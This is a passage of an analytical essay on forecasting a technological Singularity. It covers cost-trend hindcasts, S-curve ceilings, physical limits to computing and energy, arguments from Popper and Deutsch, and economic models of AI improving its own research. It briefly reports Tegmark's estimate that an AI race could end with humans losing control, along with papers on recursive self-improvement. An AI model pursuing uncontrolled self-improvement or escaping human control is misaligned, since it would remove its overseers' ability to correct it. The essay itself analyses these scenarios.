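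To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last $m$ years, multiply it by $\tau$ and add it to the latest value. This forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and after $\tau$ years their combined variance is $K^2\tau$. The average itself is also slightly wrong, with a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which contributes $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together,

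$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

For short forecasts, nearly all of the error comes from new shocks. The error from not knowing the true rate of progress is the same size when $\tau$ equals $m$, and larger when $\tau$ exceeds $m$.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts. They picked a past date, used six years of data up to then to forecast a technology's cost up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecast with the record. Repeating this for every possible starting year and 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer, gave 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because one good year tends to lead to another. Letting 63% of each shock carry over into the next year made the model consistent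 with the errors. For a long record, this multiplies the variance by a little under 1.9.

The result is impressive because it covers industries with almost nothing in common, and the errors include the effect of past changes in trend. But it may somewhat overstate how accurate forecasters can be, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the full record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. Second, in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, real progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, although there were fewer data to test this.

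### Turning a cost trend into a range of years

The method gives a range of costs for a chosen year, and it can also give a range of years for a chosen cost. For example, it can estimate when transistors will be a thousand times cheaper than at the end of their data series. That series has 38 years of data, with $\mu = -0.50$ and $K = 0.24$, so the price falls by about 39% in a typical year.

A thousandfold fall is a drop of 6.91 in the natural logarithm, which takes 13.8 years at the trend rate of 0.50 a year. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the trend, gives a range of about 9.5 to 21 years. After 9.5 years the trend has fallen by 4.75, and adding 1.96 standard deviations (2.18) gives 6.93, just enough for a thousandfold fall. After 21.2 years the trend has fallen by 10.60, and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations (now 3.70) gives 6.90.

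The table gives the same calculation for other cases, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates.

| Technology and threshold | Years on the trend | 95% range in years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors, 1,000 times cheaper | 14 | 9.5–21 |
| Memory chips, 1,000 times cheaper | 15 | 8–34 |
| Transistors, a billion times cheaper | 41 | 32–57 |
| Solar panels, 10 times cheaper | 23 | 9–113 |

It is much easier to predict that a technology will get cheaper than when it will reach a given price. Memory chips improved nearly as fast as transistors, but less steadily, and this alone doubles the width of the range of forecast dates. For solar panels, the shocks are larger than the average yearly gain, so a forecast date is close to meaningless. Even so, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would be more expensive in 2030 than in 2013.

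Kurzweil's two thresholds, the point at which a year's new computers match all human brains and the Singularity itself, differ by a factor of a billion. Even for a very steady technology, the forecast range for when it will have improved by that factor is 25 years wide. This range assumes that the random walk keeps the same drift for half a century, but the main hindcasts only tested forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

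Forecasts also depend on what is assumed to drive the trend. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production rises. The two laws produced almost equally accurate forecasts because production usually grew exponentially too, which makes them indistinguishable. But they give different dates if demand weakens. Under Wright's law, costs fall more slowly once production stops growing, so a forecast by calendar year will be too early.

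### Modis's ceiling

Modis's more basic objection to all of these extrapolations is that no exponential lasts. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he asks how soon one could tell that a trend is the early part of an S-curve. When growth has reached 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher than the S-curve, and Modis thinks most people would agree that the two can no longer be confused. At that point, the ceiling is between seven and eight times the level already reached.

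He applies this to Kurzweil's "knee", the moment when an exponential trend supposedly starts to transform society. He argues that a process can't have had a serious effect before completing about a tenth of its growth, and in his examples the knee comes at 7 to 13% of the ceiling. He concludes that the process can then grow by at most a factor of 14, too little for a Singularity. One example is total American oil production, which followed an exponential for over ninety years and left it only from 1951, at about 20% of the ceiling.

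A gap of 15% is easy to miss in practice, because two processors released in the same year can differ by far more than that in their number of transistors. Even a forecaster who sees that growth has slowed may not know where it will stop. Suppose a quantity is at 10% of its ceiling, and measurement errors mean the forecaster knows only that it is between 5% and 15% below the old exponential. The shortfall equals the share of the ceiling reached, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 times the present level. At the midpoint, the same uncertainty puts the shortfall between 45% and 55%, and the ceiling between 1.8 and 2.2 times the present level. Real forecasters do worse early on, because they must also estimate the exponential from the same data.

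In Modis's own chapter, an S-curve fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 flattens out this century below about 10 billion. One fitted to population since the time of Christ gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached around the year 2700. Modis gives the second ceiling an error of 75% either way, with 90% confidence, but even the bottom of that range is over 400 billion, more than forty times the first ceiling. Like the margins on critical times, this error assumes that the curve is right.

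### How his forecasts did

In 2012 Modis expected Moore's law to last about three more generations, with the number of transistors on a processor growing by less than a factor of eight before reaching a ceiling in the late 2020s. He took Intel's Poulson processor, due that year, as evidence that the slowdown had begun. Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors, so his forecast implied a ceiling below about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a single chip released in 2023, has 92 billion. The two chips come from different manufacturers, but only a very large difference between the manufacturers could make the forecast correct. The number of transistors doubled about every 27 months between the two chips, so growth did slow a little, as Modis expected, but the number far exceeded his ceiling.

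Modis also wrote that the internet rush was over. He thought the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, the European Union would not go much above 67%, and the rest of the world would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. He expected another wave of growth eventually, but only after a decade or so of slow growth. According to the International Telecommunication Union, about 5.3 billion people were online in 2022. Even if that included everyone in the United States and the European Union, more than 60% of people in the rest of the world were online. About nine in ten people in both the United States and the European Union now use the internet.

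S-curves have also given some good forecasts. Using data up to 1988, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, Modis predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of American deaths in the 1990s, and it did. But nothing in the early data shows whether a forecast will turn out to be right, like the one for AIDS, or wrong, like the one for transistors.

### Kurzweil's reply

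The publishers printed a response from Kurzweil with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He complained that he had made the point about S-curves himself, and argued that exponential growth continues through a succession of them. He also thought Modis had measured the wrong things, because the number of people online cannot exceed the population and the number of transistors on a chip reflects only one technology. He considered calculations per second per dollar the basic measure, and his data showed no slowdown in it up to 2008.

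Kurzweil was right that a new technology can exceed the limits of the one it replaces, and Nordhaus's series spans several such changes since the 1940s. Modis accepts this but argues that the small S-curves together form a larger one, which also levels off. To find the position on the larger curve, he uses product lifetimes, which should be longest in the middle. For Microsoft Windows, he took the longest-lived version, Windows XP, as the midpoint and expected the product line to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then lasted longer than XP before its successor appeared, which moved the midpoint, so the limit of the larger curve is no easier to find early than the limits of the smaller ones.

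Kurzweil also accepts that growth has a limit, but he puts the physical limit on computing a further factor of trillions away. The two men therefore expect a curve of the same shape but disagree about its height, which cannot be determined from the trend so far.

Kurzweil added that software also improves. He cited the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. A hardware trend can therefore greatly understate progress on a particular problem. But this is one well-defined problem that experts had worked on for years, and Kurzweil offers no reason to think that programs for open-ended work improved at the same rate.

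### The effort behind a steady trend

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measured the research needed to sustain Moore's law, the exponential growth in the density of computer chips. Doubling that density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The trend held for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers, while each researcher's contribution to it shrank by about 7% a year.

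The date therefore depends on research budgets. On these figures, each doubling of density makes researchers about 13% less productive. If the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset this, a thousandfold gain in density takes 20 years. If their number had stopped growing at the start, and the difficulty kept rising at the same rate per doubling, the same gain would take about 40 years. A forecaster could not tell from the price data that hiring was about to stop.

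Jonathan Huebner, a physicist working for the US Navy, found in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that the rate of innovation per person had peaked in 1873 and fallen ever since. He took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. Kurzweil called the list arbitrary, an objection that applies equally to the milestones in his own book. The futurist John Smart argued that much of today's innovation takes place inside machines, where the people who compile such lists don't see it.

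Dividing by population is the weaker step. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so a constant number of innovations per year would appear as a fall of over three quarters. The rate per person might be a reasonable measure of how inventive the average person is, and its fall fits what Bloom and his colleagues found about researchers, but the speed of technological change depends on the total. Huebner's list also gives the opposite result to those of Modis and Panov, where events become more frequent towards the present, and this is another reason not to rely on counts of events.

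### From a component to a society

Better data on chips would narrow the range of years for a given price of computing, but would not show what becomes possible at that price. Vinge made this point in a comment printed alongside Kurzweil's. He thought the critical questions were how much computation and what software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. A cost trend can help answer the last question once the others are settled. Nordhaus's index leaves out the cost and productivity of software, along with networks and everything else people need to make a computer useful.

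People may take a long time to change how they work, even when the computers exist. Productivity growth slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s, and Coyle and Hampton asked whether slower progress in computing was to blame. The timing does not fit, because computing kept getting cheaper at close to its long-run pace for another decade. They concluded that computing power was not holding productivity back, and that firms more likely lacked the skills, organisation and other investments needed to use it. Someone who correctly predicted the price of computing in 2015 would therefore still have been wrong about the economy if they had assumed that growth would speed up as computing got cheaper.

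## What physics says about singularities, limits and prediction

Scientists who decline to date the Singularity have three different reasons. The first is that a formula no longer describes anything real once it reaches infinity. The second is that the laws of physics limit how far computing and energy use can grow. The third, which is more a matter of logic than of physics, is that nobody can know in advance what people will discover. Each reason rules out different forecasts, and some published dates are consistent with all three.

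### Infinity as the sign of a failed theory

The astrophysicist Piet Hut of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton argued in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017) that when a prediction leads to division by zero, new laws must take over, and that we can learn nothing more from the infinity.

One of his examples is the atom. Physicists first pictured electrons circling the nucleus like planets around the sun. But a circling charge gives off radiation and loses energy, so the electron should spiral inward until its distance from the nucleus is zero and the attraction is infinite. For hydrogen, the standard calculation gives

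$$r(t) = r_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{t_c}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad t_c \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-11}\ \text{seconds}$$

where $r_0$ is the atom's normal radius. This is a finite-time singularity with a precise date, derived from well-tested physics, and it is wrong. Nobody took it as a forecast that atoms would collapse. Physicists spent decades building quantum theory, in which the infinity does not appear.

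Hut's other example is the black hole. General relativity, the standard theory of gravity, predicts a point of infinite density at its centre. Hut says the word "singularity" here is "just a matter of speech", physicists' shorthand for an unknown core that a better theory will describe without infinities.

The formulas in the two examples fail at different stages. An electron in its lowest state doesn't radiate, so in a normal hydrogen atom it never begins to fall, and the formula is wrong from the start. A massive star does collapse into a black hole, and only the last stage is in doubt. Someone who thinks technological growth resembles the star can accept everything Hut says about infinities and still expect an upheaval.

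Physicists also know roughly where general relativity should fail. The speed of light, the strength of gravity and Planck's constant together give a length of about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres, below which physicists need a theory they don't yet have. Nobody has found comparable constants for economic growth. Hut's rule implies that a hyperbola must stop fitting before its critical time, but without such constants we can't calculate how long before. World population left von Foerster's curve about half a century early, but another curve might hold until the final year.

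Advocates reply that they never predicted an infinity. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, concedes in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that progress goes to infinity in simplified models of an intelligence explosion, but calls this implausible in reality. It expects a plateau, possibly after an enormous increase. Kurzweil also rejected infinite growth, and Johansen and Sornette interpreted their date of 2052 as a change of regime.

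This reply is good, and Hut does not answer it in his essay. His technological example is Moore's law, which is exponential and so never involves division by zero. He says that nobody can extrapolate such a trend beyond its range of validity. That is true, but it is a separate point from the one about infinities, and it gives a forecaster a reason to widen the range of dates rather than give no dates.

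### The least heat a computation can make

Physical limits look more promising for settling the matter because they can be quantified. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer of IBM calculated the minimum heat a computer must produce when it erases information.

He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two wells, which stand for zero and one. A reset moves the particle to "one" wherever it started. Before the reset the particle could be in either well, and afterwards it can be in only one, so the number of possible states has halved. That lowers the entropy of the bit by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Since the total entropy of a closed system cannot fall, the surroundings must take up the difference as heat. At temperature $T$, this comes to at least

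$$E = kT \ln 2$$

per bit. At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, $E$ is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, and a joule pays for at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures. Landauer added that his reasoning gave no guarantee that any machine could reach this minimum.

To compare the bound with real chips, one has to decide how many bits a calculation erases. Forethought assumes about ten for one floating-point operation, a basic step of arithmetic. This puts the limit near $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule, against about $10^{13}$ for the chips of early 2025. The gap is a factor of three million, and since

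$$\log_2\left(3 \times 10^{6}\right) \approx 21.5$$

energy efficiency can double between 21 and 22 more times before it reaches the limit.

Today's kind of chip will probably stop improving well before it reaches Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate that chips using CMOS, the standard transistor technology, could become about 200 times more efficient, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. The chip also uses energy to charge the wires between transistors, and some current leaks away even when nothing switches.

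A factor of 200 is 7.6 doublings. Ho and his colleagues report that efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that rate, the technology would reach its limit around 2044, with a range of 2038 to 2050. This happens to match Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, but a trend he relied on would end then unless a new technology took over.

Even such a date depends on the assumed pace of improvement. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) projected that the trend would reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years, assuming efficiency doubles every 1.57 years. If it doubles every 2.7 years, the same improvement takes 26 to 103 years.

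There may also be a way around the limit. Landauer thought a useful computer had to erase information, because a machine that kept every intermediate result would fill up. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, whose inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs. Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, so a reversible computer could in principle go below it. Engineers have built reversible circuits that save energy, but Ho and his colleagues point out that taking full advantage of reversible computing would require substantially redesigning the hardware.

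### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd of MIT looked for a limit on computing speed that no redesign could avoid. He asked how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run if it put all of its energy into computing.

To perform a logical operation, a physical system has to change from one state to another that is distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this change, $\pi\hbar/2E$, where $E$ is the system's average energy and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. A computer can therefore perform at most

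$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors changes nothing, because each one then runs proportionally slower. A kilogram of matter has an energy of $mc^2$, or $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, so the maximum is about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second.

The memory of Lloyd's laptop would be a plasma at nearly a billion degrees, which he likens to a thermonuclear explosion. If the laptop made one error in every ten billion operations, it would need $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts to correct them, slightly more than the total output of the sun. Lloyd also worked out a less extreme version, which would store one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and perform about $10^{40}$ operations a second.

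The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, performs about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision. The distance to the ultimate laptop is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{50}}{9.9 \times 10^{14}}\right) \approx 119$$

doublings, and the distance to the ordinary-matter version is 83. The comparison is rough, since the chip does not weigh exactly a kilogram and a floating-point operation takes many logical ones. But an error of a factor of 1,000 would change the count by only ten.

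The table shows how long those doublings would take if the next one takes two years, under different assumptions about the pace after that. The Landauer column refers to operations per joule and the other two to operations per second per kilogram.

| Length of later doublings | Years to Landauer's limit (21.5 doublings) | Years to Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter (83) | Years to Lloyd's ultimate limit (119) |
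|---|---|---|---|
| Always two years | 43 | 166 | 238 |
| Each 1% shorter than the last | 39 | 113 | 140 |
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 18 | 20 | 20 |

Physics determines the number of doublings in each column, but not which row is right. In the top row, the computer reaches the ultimate limit after more than two centuries of steady progress. In the bottom row, it gets there in 20 years, with nearly a hundred of the doublings in the last two years. Someone who believes in the bottom row can therefore accept the limit and hardly change their predicted date.

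Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and expected it to break down but could not say when. He noted that two more decades of the trend would lead to computers that process information on single atoms. Those two decades ended in 2020, when each transistor still contained many thousands of atoms.

Dan Roberts, a physicist who moved into AI research, makes a similar calculation in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. Developers train AI systems on large numbers of graphics processing units, or GPUs. If someone gathered about $10^{37}$ GPUs in one place, they would weigh more than a hundred million suns, and their gravity would turn them into a black hole. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about $10^4$. Roberts writes that the cycle of machines designing better machines "will stop." He thinks this limit matters to people who imagine a god with unbounded computing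 power, but probably has no practical importance for those who regard AI as a technology, even an incredibly transformative one.

Money would run out much earlier. Roberts put the cost of a computer for training the best models of the time at about $100 million and the world's yearly output at about $100 trillion, which is a million times more, or about 20 doublings. This limit is no more useful for dating a fast phase, because a large enough speed-up would also raise the world's output.

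### Boiling the oceans

The limit on total energy use is much closer than the limit on computing. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated what would happen if world energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. Starting from 18 trillion watts, it would exceed the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth in just over 400 years, and the sun's entire output in 1,300. After another 1,100 years, it would match the output of every star in the galaxy, but people could not have reached most of those stars by then, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

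Switching to nuclear fusion would not help, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets hotter. Murphy balances the heat coming in against the heat going out:

$$T = \left(\frac{S + p_0\,e^{rt}}{4\sigma}\right)^{1/4} + 33$$

Here $T$ is the surface temperature in kelvin and $S$ is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 961 watts per square metre of the disc it presents to the sun. Human power use, spread over the same disc, was $p_0 \approx 0.11$ watts per square metre in 2000, and it grows at the rate $r$. The constant $\sigma$ relates temperature to radiation, and the 33 is a rough allowance for the greenhouse effect.

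Water boils at 373 kelvin. Keeping the surface that hot, with 33 kelvin of the warmth coming from the greenhouse effect, would take $4\sigma(373 - 33)^4$, or 3,031 watts per square metre, of which sunlight supplies 961. People would have to supply the other 2,070, about 19,000 times as much as in 2000, or a little over 14 doublings. At 2.3% growth a year, a doubling takes 30 years, so the oceans would boil after about 430 years. This heat alone would warm the surface by one degree after only seven doublings.

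As with computing, the limit is a fixed number of doublings away, so the date depends on the growth rate. If energy use grows by 1% a year, the same formula puts the boiling point almost 1,000 years away. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), which models Earth-like planets in general, also finds that exponential growth in energy use would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. At 30% a year, the rate Davidson used to mark explosive growth, the formula gives 38 years.

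Murphy says he is not making a prediction. In a 2011 version on his blog, Do the Math, he called his own assumptions "deeply flawed" and said that this was the point, because he wanted to show where unlimited growth leads. He thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades.

Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long dispute that often sets natural scientists against economists. The economists reply that higher productivity and substitution can relax the limits. The energy used per dollar of output has been falling by about 1% a year, but Murphy argues that this decline cannot continue forever if energy use is flat. He says food, fuel and materials would shrink to a vanishing share of the economy and become almost free, and one person could then buy them all and raise the price.

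The waste-heat limit constrains some forecasts of what happens after growth takes off. In Hanson's possible next growth mode, the economy doubles about every ten weeks. If energy use kept pace, it would double 14 times in under three years, and the waste heat would boil the oceans. Growth at that speed would therefore have to end quickly, use far less energy per unit of output, or move off the planet. But Hanson's mode could begin in 2030 or 2130 without contradicting Murphy's equation.

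### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. Human knowledge strongly affects history, he reasoned, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how that knowledge will grow. Anyone who could say today what a physicist will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery. Therefore, nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on the growth of knowledge.

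Popper's argument goes further than Vinge, who thought people could foresee events fairly well until greater-than-human minds arrived. The Long Now Foundation observes that people now treat what lies beyond that point as "not just unknown, but unknowable". Popper's argument also applies to next year's discoveries, including the research that might lead to such minds.

In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb applies similar reasoning to the brain. He compares AI to space travel. Rockets improved quickly, but astronomers' estimates of the size of the universe grew even faster, so the goal got further away. Similarly, futurologists count transistors while neuroscientists keep finding that a single neuron does more than anyone thought. He concludes that nobody can predict what science will learn about intelligence, what technology copying it would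 require or how long that would take. Like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, this argument is weaker against AI systems that do not copy the brain.

Popper's argument rules out fewer predictions than it seems to. Nobody can predict that engineers will build a thinking machine by a particular method without knowing that method, but a forecaster can still predict that somebody will find one that works by 2040. Farmer and Lafond's formula, for example, gave useful ranges for future costs, and using it didn't require knowing which inventions would lower them. Popper also accepted that social scientists could test theories by predicting what will happen under given conditions.

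Forecasters are in a worse position when they have no trend to extend and progress depends on a missing idea. Suppose that human-level AI needs one such idea, and that the chance of somebody finding it is 2% in any year. The idea then has an even chance of turning up within 35 years, and an 80% chance of taking between 5 and 115. Forecasters can calculate these probabilities without knowing what the idea is. But a 4% chance per year would halve all three figures, and nobody has a record of similar ideas that would help them choose between 2% and 4%. Solomonoff faced this difficulty when he gave 1 to 50 years for a general theory of problem solving.

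David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped to found quantum computing, would reject even the wide range. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation as the date of an eclipse follows from the laws of motion, from prophecy, which is an attempt to know what is not yet knowable. He considers it prophecy to assign probabilities to the future of civilisation, as the astronomer Martin Rees did when he estimated that ours had about an even chance of surviving the century. A player of Russian roulette knows the possible outcomes and the odds, but people in 1900 could not have estimated the odds of nuclear power because they had never conceived of it.

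I find Deutsch convincing that these probabilities are not measured frequencies. A forecaster who gives the Singularity a 30% chance by 2040 is expressing a degree of belief, since there has never been a Singularity to count. Other people can still check a forecaster's degrees of belief by seeing whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If they do, the forecasts carry information, whether or not an explanation lies behind them. But almost all such checks concern ordinary questions that resolve within a few years, so a good score is weak evidence that the forecaster can predict an unprecedented event decades away. Popper's and Deutsch's arguments therefore seem to me to rule out detailed descriptions of future technology and exact dates for undiscovered ideas, but to leave room for wide probability ranges that nobody can yet validate.

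Deutsch also disputes that a Singularity in Vinge's sense will ever happen. He holds that people can already understand anything that is understandable, so a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory, which they could add to their own minds. If he is right, Vinge's strong superhumanity is impossible, but technological change could still become extremely fast.

### Physicists on both sides

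The British physicist Richard A. L. Jones has criticised the Singularity at length, notably in *Against Transhumanism: The Delusion of Technological Transcendence* (2016). His objections are mostly about particular technologies. Molecules constantly jostle anything as small as a cell's machinery, and surfaces at that scale stick together, so engineers cannot simply shrink the rigid machines they know. This problem applies to the brain-mapping robots that Kurzweil expected by 2030. In another essay, *Your Mind Will Not Be Uploaded*, Jones argues that the brain's basic unit of computation is the molecule, not the neuron. He also thinks the pace of innovation results from political and economic choices, so no curve can determine it in advance.

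Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacks the idea more broadly in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that exponential trends always end, and that the technology billionaires who promise a Singularity have mistaken a temporary run of growth for a law. Like Modis's argument, his does not establish how much growth will occur before the trend ends.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, starts from the same limits as these critics but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he uses Lloyd's figure to argue that computers could keep doubling in power every couple of years for more than two centuries. He gave no year for human-level AI in the book and stressed how much the experts disagreed. But in 2025 he did put a probability on an unprecedented event, estimating a chance of about 90% that a race to build such AI would end with people losing control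 of it.

In 2015 the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin co-founded Metaculus, a website where anyone can give probabilities for future events and get a score when the answer is known. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) treats human-level AI as something that could arrive within years, and urges governments to prevent it. Deutsch would call this prophecy, but Aguirre's approach at least produces forecasts that can be publicly shown to be wrong.

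Other well-known physicists have warned about AI without predicting when it will arrive. The South China Morning Post's *Contemplating whether machine intelligence could render humankind redundant* lists Stephen Hawking and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek among those who signed a 2015 open letter about the technology's risks and benefits.

No one seems to have surveyed physicists in general about whether or when they expect a Singularity. The large surveys on the timing of human-level AI were of AI researchers. The physicists in this debate wrote books, founded organisations or fitted curves because they already had strong opinions, so they are not a representative sample of their profession. Among them, von Foerster named an exact date, while Hut thought the whole idea was a misunderstanding.

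## Models in which AI speeds up its own improvement

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out how hard each new design is to find. Economists have added that difficulty and shown that growth explodes only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of finding the next one slows it down. Researchers can estimate both effects from data, and if the condition holds, the growth equation also gives a date for the explosion.

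### The feedback condition

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling $A$ halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Let $R$ be research effort and $\theta$ a constant. Then

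$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort adds. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The number $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Solomonoff's equations are the special case $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0$, in which ideas never get harder to find.

Dividing by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $\theta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive $\beta$, this rate falls as $A$ rises. It stays steady only if $\lambda$ times the growth rate of research effort equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of $A$. For each 1% of growth in effort, efficiency then grows by $\rho = \lambda/\beta$ percent, a ratio called the return to research.

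Now let AI do the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. Setting $R = A$ gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This is Johansen and Sornette's equation for population, with $d = \lambda - \beta$. If $\rho$ is below 1, $d$ is negative and each doubling takes longer than the last. If $\rho$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If $\rho$ is above 1, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date.

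Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the first doubling after automation takes six months. With $\rho = 1.25$, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last: 6 months, then 5.2, then 4.5. In the model, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in 2.9 years and infinitely efficient in 3.9. With $\rho = 0.8$, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so the thousandfold gain takes 12.3 years, with more than two years for the tenth doubling alone. At the threshold, $\rho = 1$, every doubling takes six months and the thousandfold gain takes five years.

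Cunningham and colleagues test whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that the growth rate rises with $A$ while all outside inputs, such as human labour and chips, stay fixed. A double exponential can pass this test without having a critical time, so evidence that AI progress is self-sustaining would not show that the curve has one.

### Estimates for software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the history of software to estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a central value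 of 8, and that returns would fall as software neared its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 co-authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, make a similar case in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). They write that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The Chinese journalist 董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that they cite studies of three areas of AI research, with central estimates of returns between about 1.2 and 1.9. If such returns last after full automation, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

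The figure of a year and a half depends heavily on the inputs. In the equation above, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before $t_c$, so it is ten times higher once 90% of the initial time has passed. If the first doubling takes six months, this tenfold increase takes 4.1 years with a return of 1.2 and 1.6 years with a return of 1.9. If the first doubling takes three months, both times halve.

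The historical returns may also mislead because companies bought far more computing power while they were hiring more researchers. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to people may have come from the extra experiments this allowed. A company that automated its research overnight would have millions more researchers but no more chips. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the authors accept that hardware limits, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

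### Work that stays hard to automate

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined the second of these obstacles in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. The tasks that machines take over become cheap, and a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that people still do. This happened with farming, which shrank to a small share of the economy as output per farmer rose enormously. Growth then depends mostly on necessary tasks that improve slowly. In the model, machines can take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year for centuries while the economy grows at a steady rate.

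In these models, an explosion occurs when machines can do every task needed to produce ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this part of the work as a single differential equation in which diminishing returns compete with self-improvement. But the last few tasks make a large difference to the speed. If AI instantly does the work that used to take 90% of a research project's hours, and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes ten times faster. At 99%, it goes a hundred times faster. The date of an explosion therefore depends on when AI can do the tasks it is worst at.

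William Nordhaus, who had also documented the rapid fall in computing prices, looked for signs of this process in the whole economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he argued that growth could accelerate without limit only if information technology could easily replace other inputs. In that case, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be earning a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. Most of these tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth had slowed. The shares of capital and of information technology were rising, but at recent rates they would take around a century to reach the levels his model associates with a singularity.

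Nordhaus's tests use data from before today's AI systems. They are better suited to detecting the economic consequences of an explosion than its start. They would give little warning of one that began inside a few companies, because AI research employs too few people to show up in national productivity figures until its products have spread.

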